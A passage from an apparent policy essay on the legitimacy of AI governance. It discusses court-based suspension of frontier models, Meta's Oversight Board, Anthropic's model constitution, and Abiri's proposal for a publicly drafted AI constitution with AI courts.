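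The draft thus protects developers from the government better than it protects the public from developers. Only the Commerce Department could ask for a suspension, so if it did nothing, people who feared a model could not bring the matter to the judge. Congress could fix this by letting state attorneys general or the evaluators bring a case. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt dangerous models itself. In November Cruz told WFTV that he hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

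Waldron observes that a court that vets bills in the last stage of their enactment works like an extra legislative chamber and is not really doing judicial review. Similarly, a panel that applied a loose standard to approve or reject every frontier model before release would be a licensing agency, even if all its members were judges.

### Meta's Oversight Board

A company can also set up something like a court for itself. In 2020, Meta created its Oversight Board, a group of outside experts, to review its decisions about what people may post on its platforms. The board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its recommendations about Meta's rules do not.

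In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a local politician, because the video contained hate speech against refugees. According to Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026), Meta had argued that none of its trusted partners had flagged the video and that it did not directly interfere with an election. Meta took the video down after the ruling. The Board also found Meta's rules on AI-generated content inadequate and recommended changes, to which Meta had 60 days to respond.

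An AI developer could create a similar board to hear complaints about its safety framework. In the earlier example of two companies, company A's board could enforce A's limit of a two-point rise in novices' success. Company B's board could enforce only B's looser limit of five points, though it could recommend a stricter one. Each company would write the rules its board enforced, as a legislature writes the laws a court applies. A board's rulings could also come too late to prevent irreversible harm.

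The Board's independence also depends on Meta. In May 2026 Meta committed a further $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. Before that, Meta had considered abandoning the Board, according to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*. Parliaments also pay for courts, but most constitutions stop them from closing a court whose rulings they dislike.

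Meta has carried out 75% of the Board's more than 300 recommendations. This is evidence of some influence, but the figure counts minor changes the same as major ones, and the Board may avoid recommending what Meta is sure to refuse. The Board had little effect on one of the largest changes of recent years, the dismantling of Meta's American fact-checking programme. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began it in January 2025, and the Board criticised the decision as hasty in April.

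Abiri argues that a body like Meta's Oversight Board can legitimate how a company uses its power over speech but cannot justify the company having that power. Abiri is writing about perceived legitimacy, but the point also holds for moral legitimacy, because a fair hearing under a company's rules does not give the company a right to make them. A legislature could supply the missing justification by creating a similar board by law, funding it publicly and giving it public rules to apply. According to Social Media Today, Meta's Board was originally meant to show how a government-appointed body might oversee every platform.

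### Constitutions for models

Anthropic calls the principles it uses to train its models a constitution. During training, the model revises its answers in light of these written principles, and the training process rewards answers that fit them. A political constitution limits the people who govern, who usually cannot change it on their own, whereas a company's constitution shapes a model's behaviour and can be rewritten by the company at will. President Trump used the word even more loosely when he compared the voluntary White House accord to "a constitution", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

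Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, takes the comparison seriously and asks what would justify calling a document of AI principles a constitution. Abiri finds two faults in a version written privately by a company. It only partly reduces opacity, because people can read the principles but still cannot tell why a model gave a particular answer. It also lacks a political community, because the people it affects had no process in which to argue and decide together.

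Abiri proposes that citizens draft the constitution instead, through public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Developers would have to use it in training every frontier model operating in the country. The plan also includes special AI courts. Abiri presents this as a thought experiment, because it assumes that AI will transform who holds power and that the training method works as developers claim.

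The proposal goes much further than Anthropic's experiment with public input, in which the company decided what to do with the results. But citizens' participation in the drafting would not by itself give the document the public's authorisation. As with a randomly selected panel, an elected legislature would still have to enact the citizens' text or authorise them to settle it. The public constitution would then be a statute drafted in an unusually open way, and it would satisfy the unitary legitimation thesis.

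A public constitution for AI models would leave out much of what frontier standards cover. A principle such as "do not help anyone make a biological weapon" specifies how a model should respond, but not how often it may fail before developers must withhold it. Two companies could train models on the same constitution and release them at very different levels of risk, so legislators would also have to set thresholds.

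Whoever adopts a constitution for AI would have to decide how hard it should be to change. If it were as difficult to amend as a political constitution, the AI courts would have the final say on broad terms like "harmful", and Waldron's objection to strong judicial review would apply to them in full. If an ordinary statute could amend it, a governing party could rewrite the principles so that every model in the country favoured the party. Ely's reasoning supports extra protection for a rule against manipulating voters, because the politicians who could repeal it might benefit from doing so. That reasoning doesn't extend to a rule on how cautious a chatbot should be about medical advice, which legislators should be free to revise as the evidence changes.
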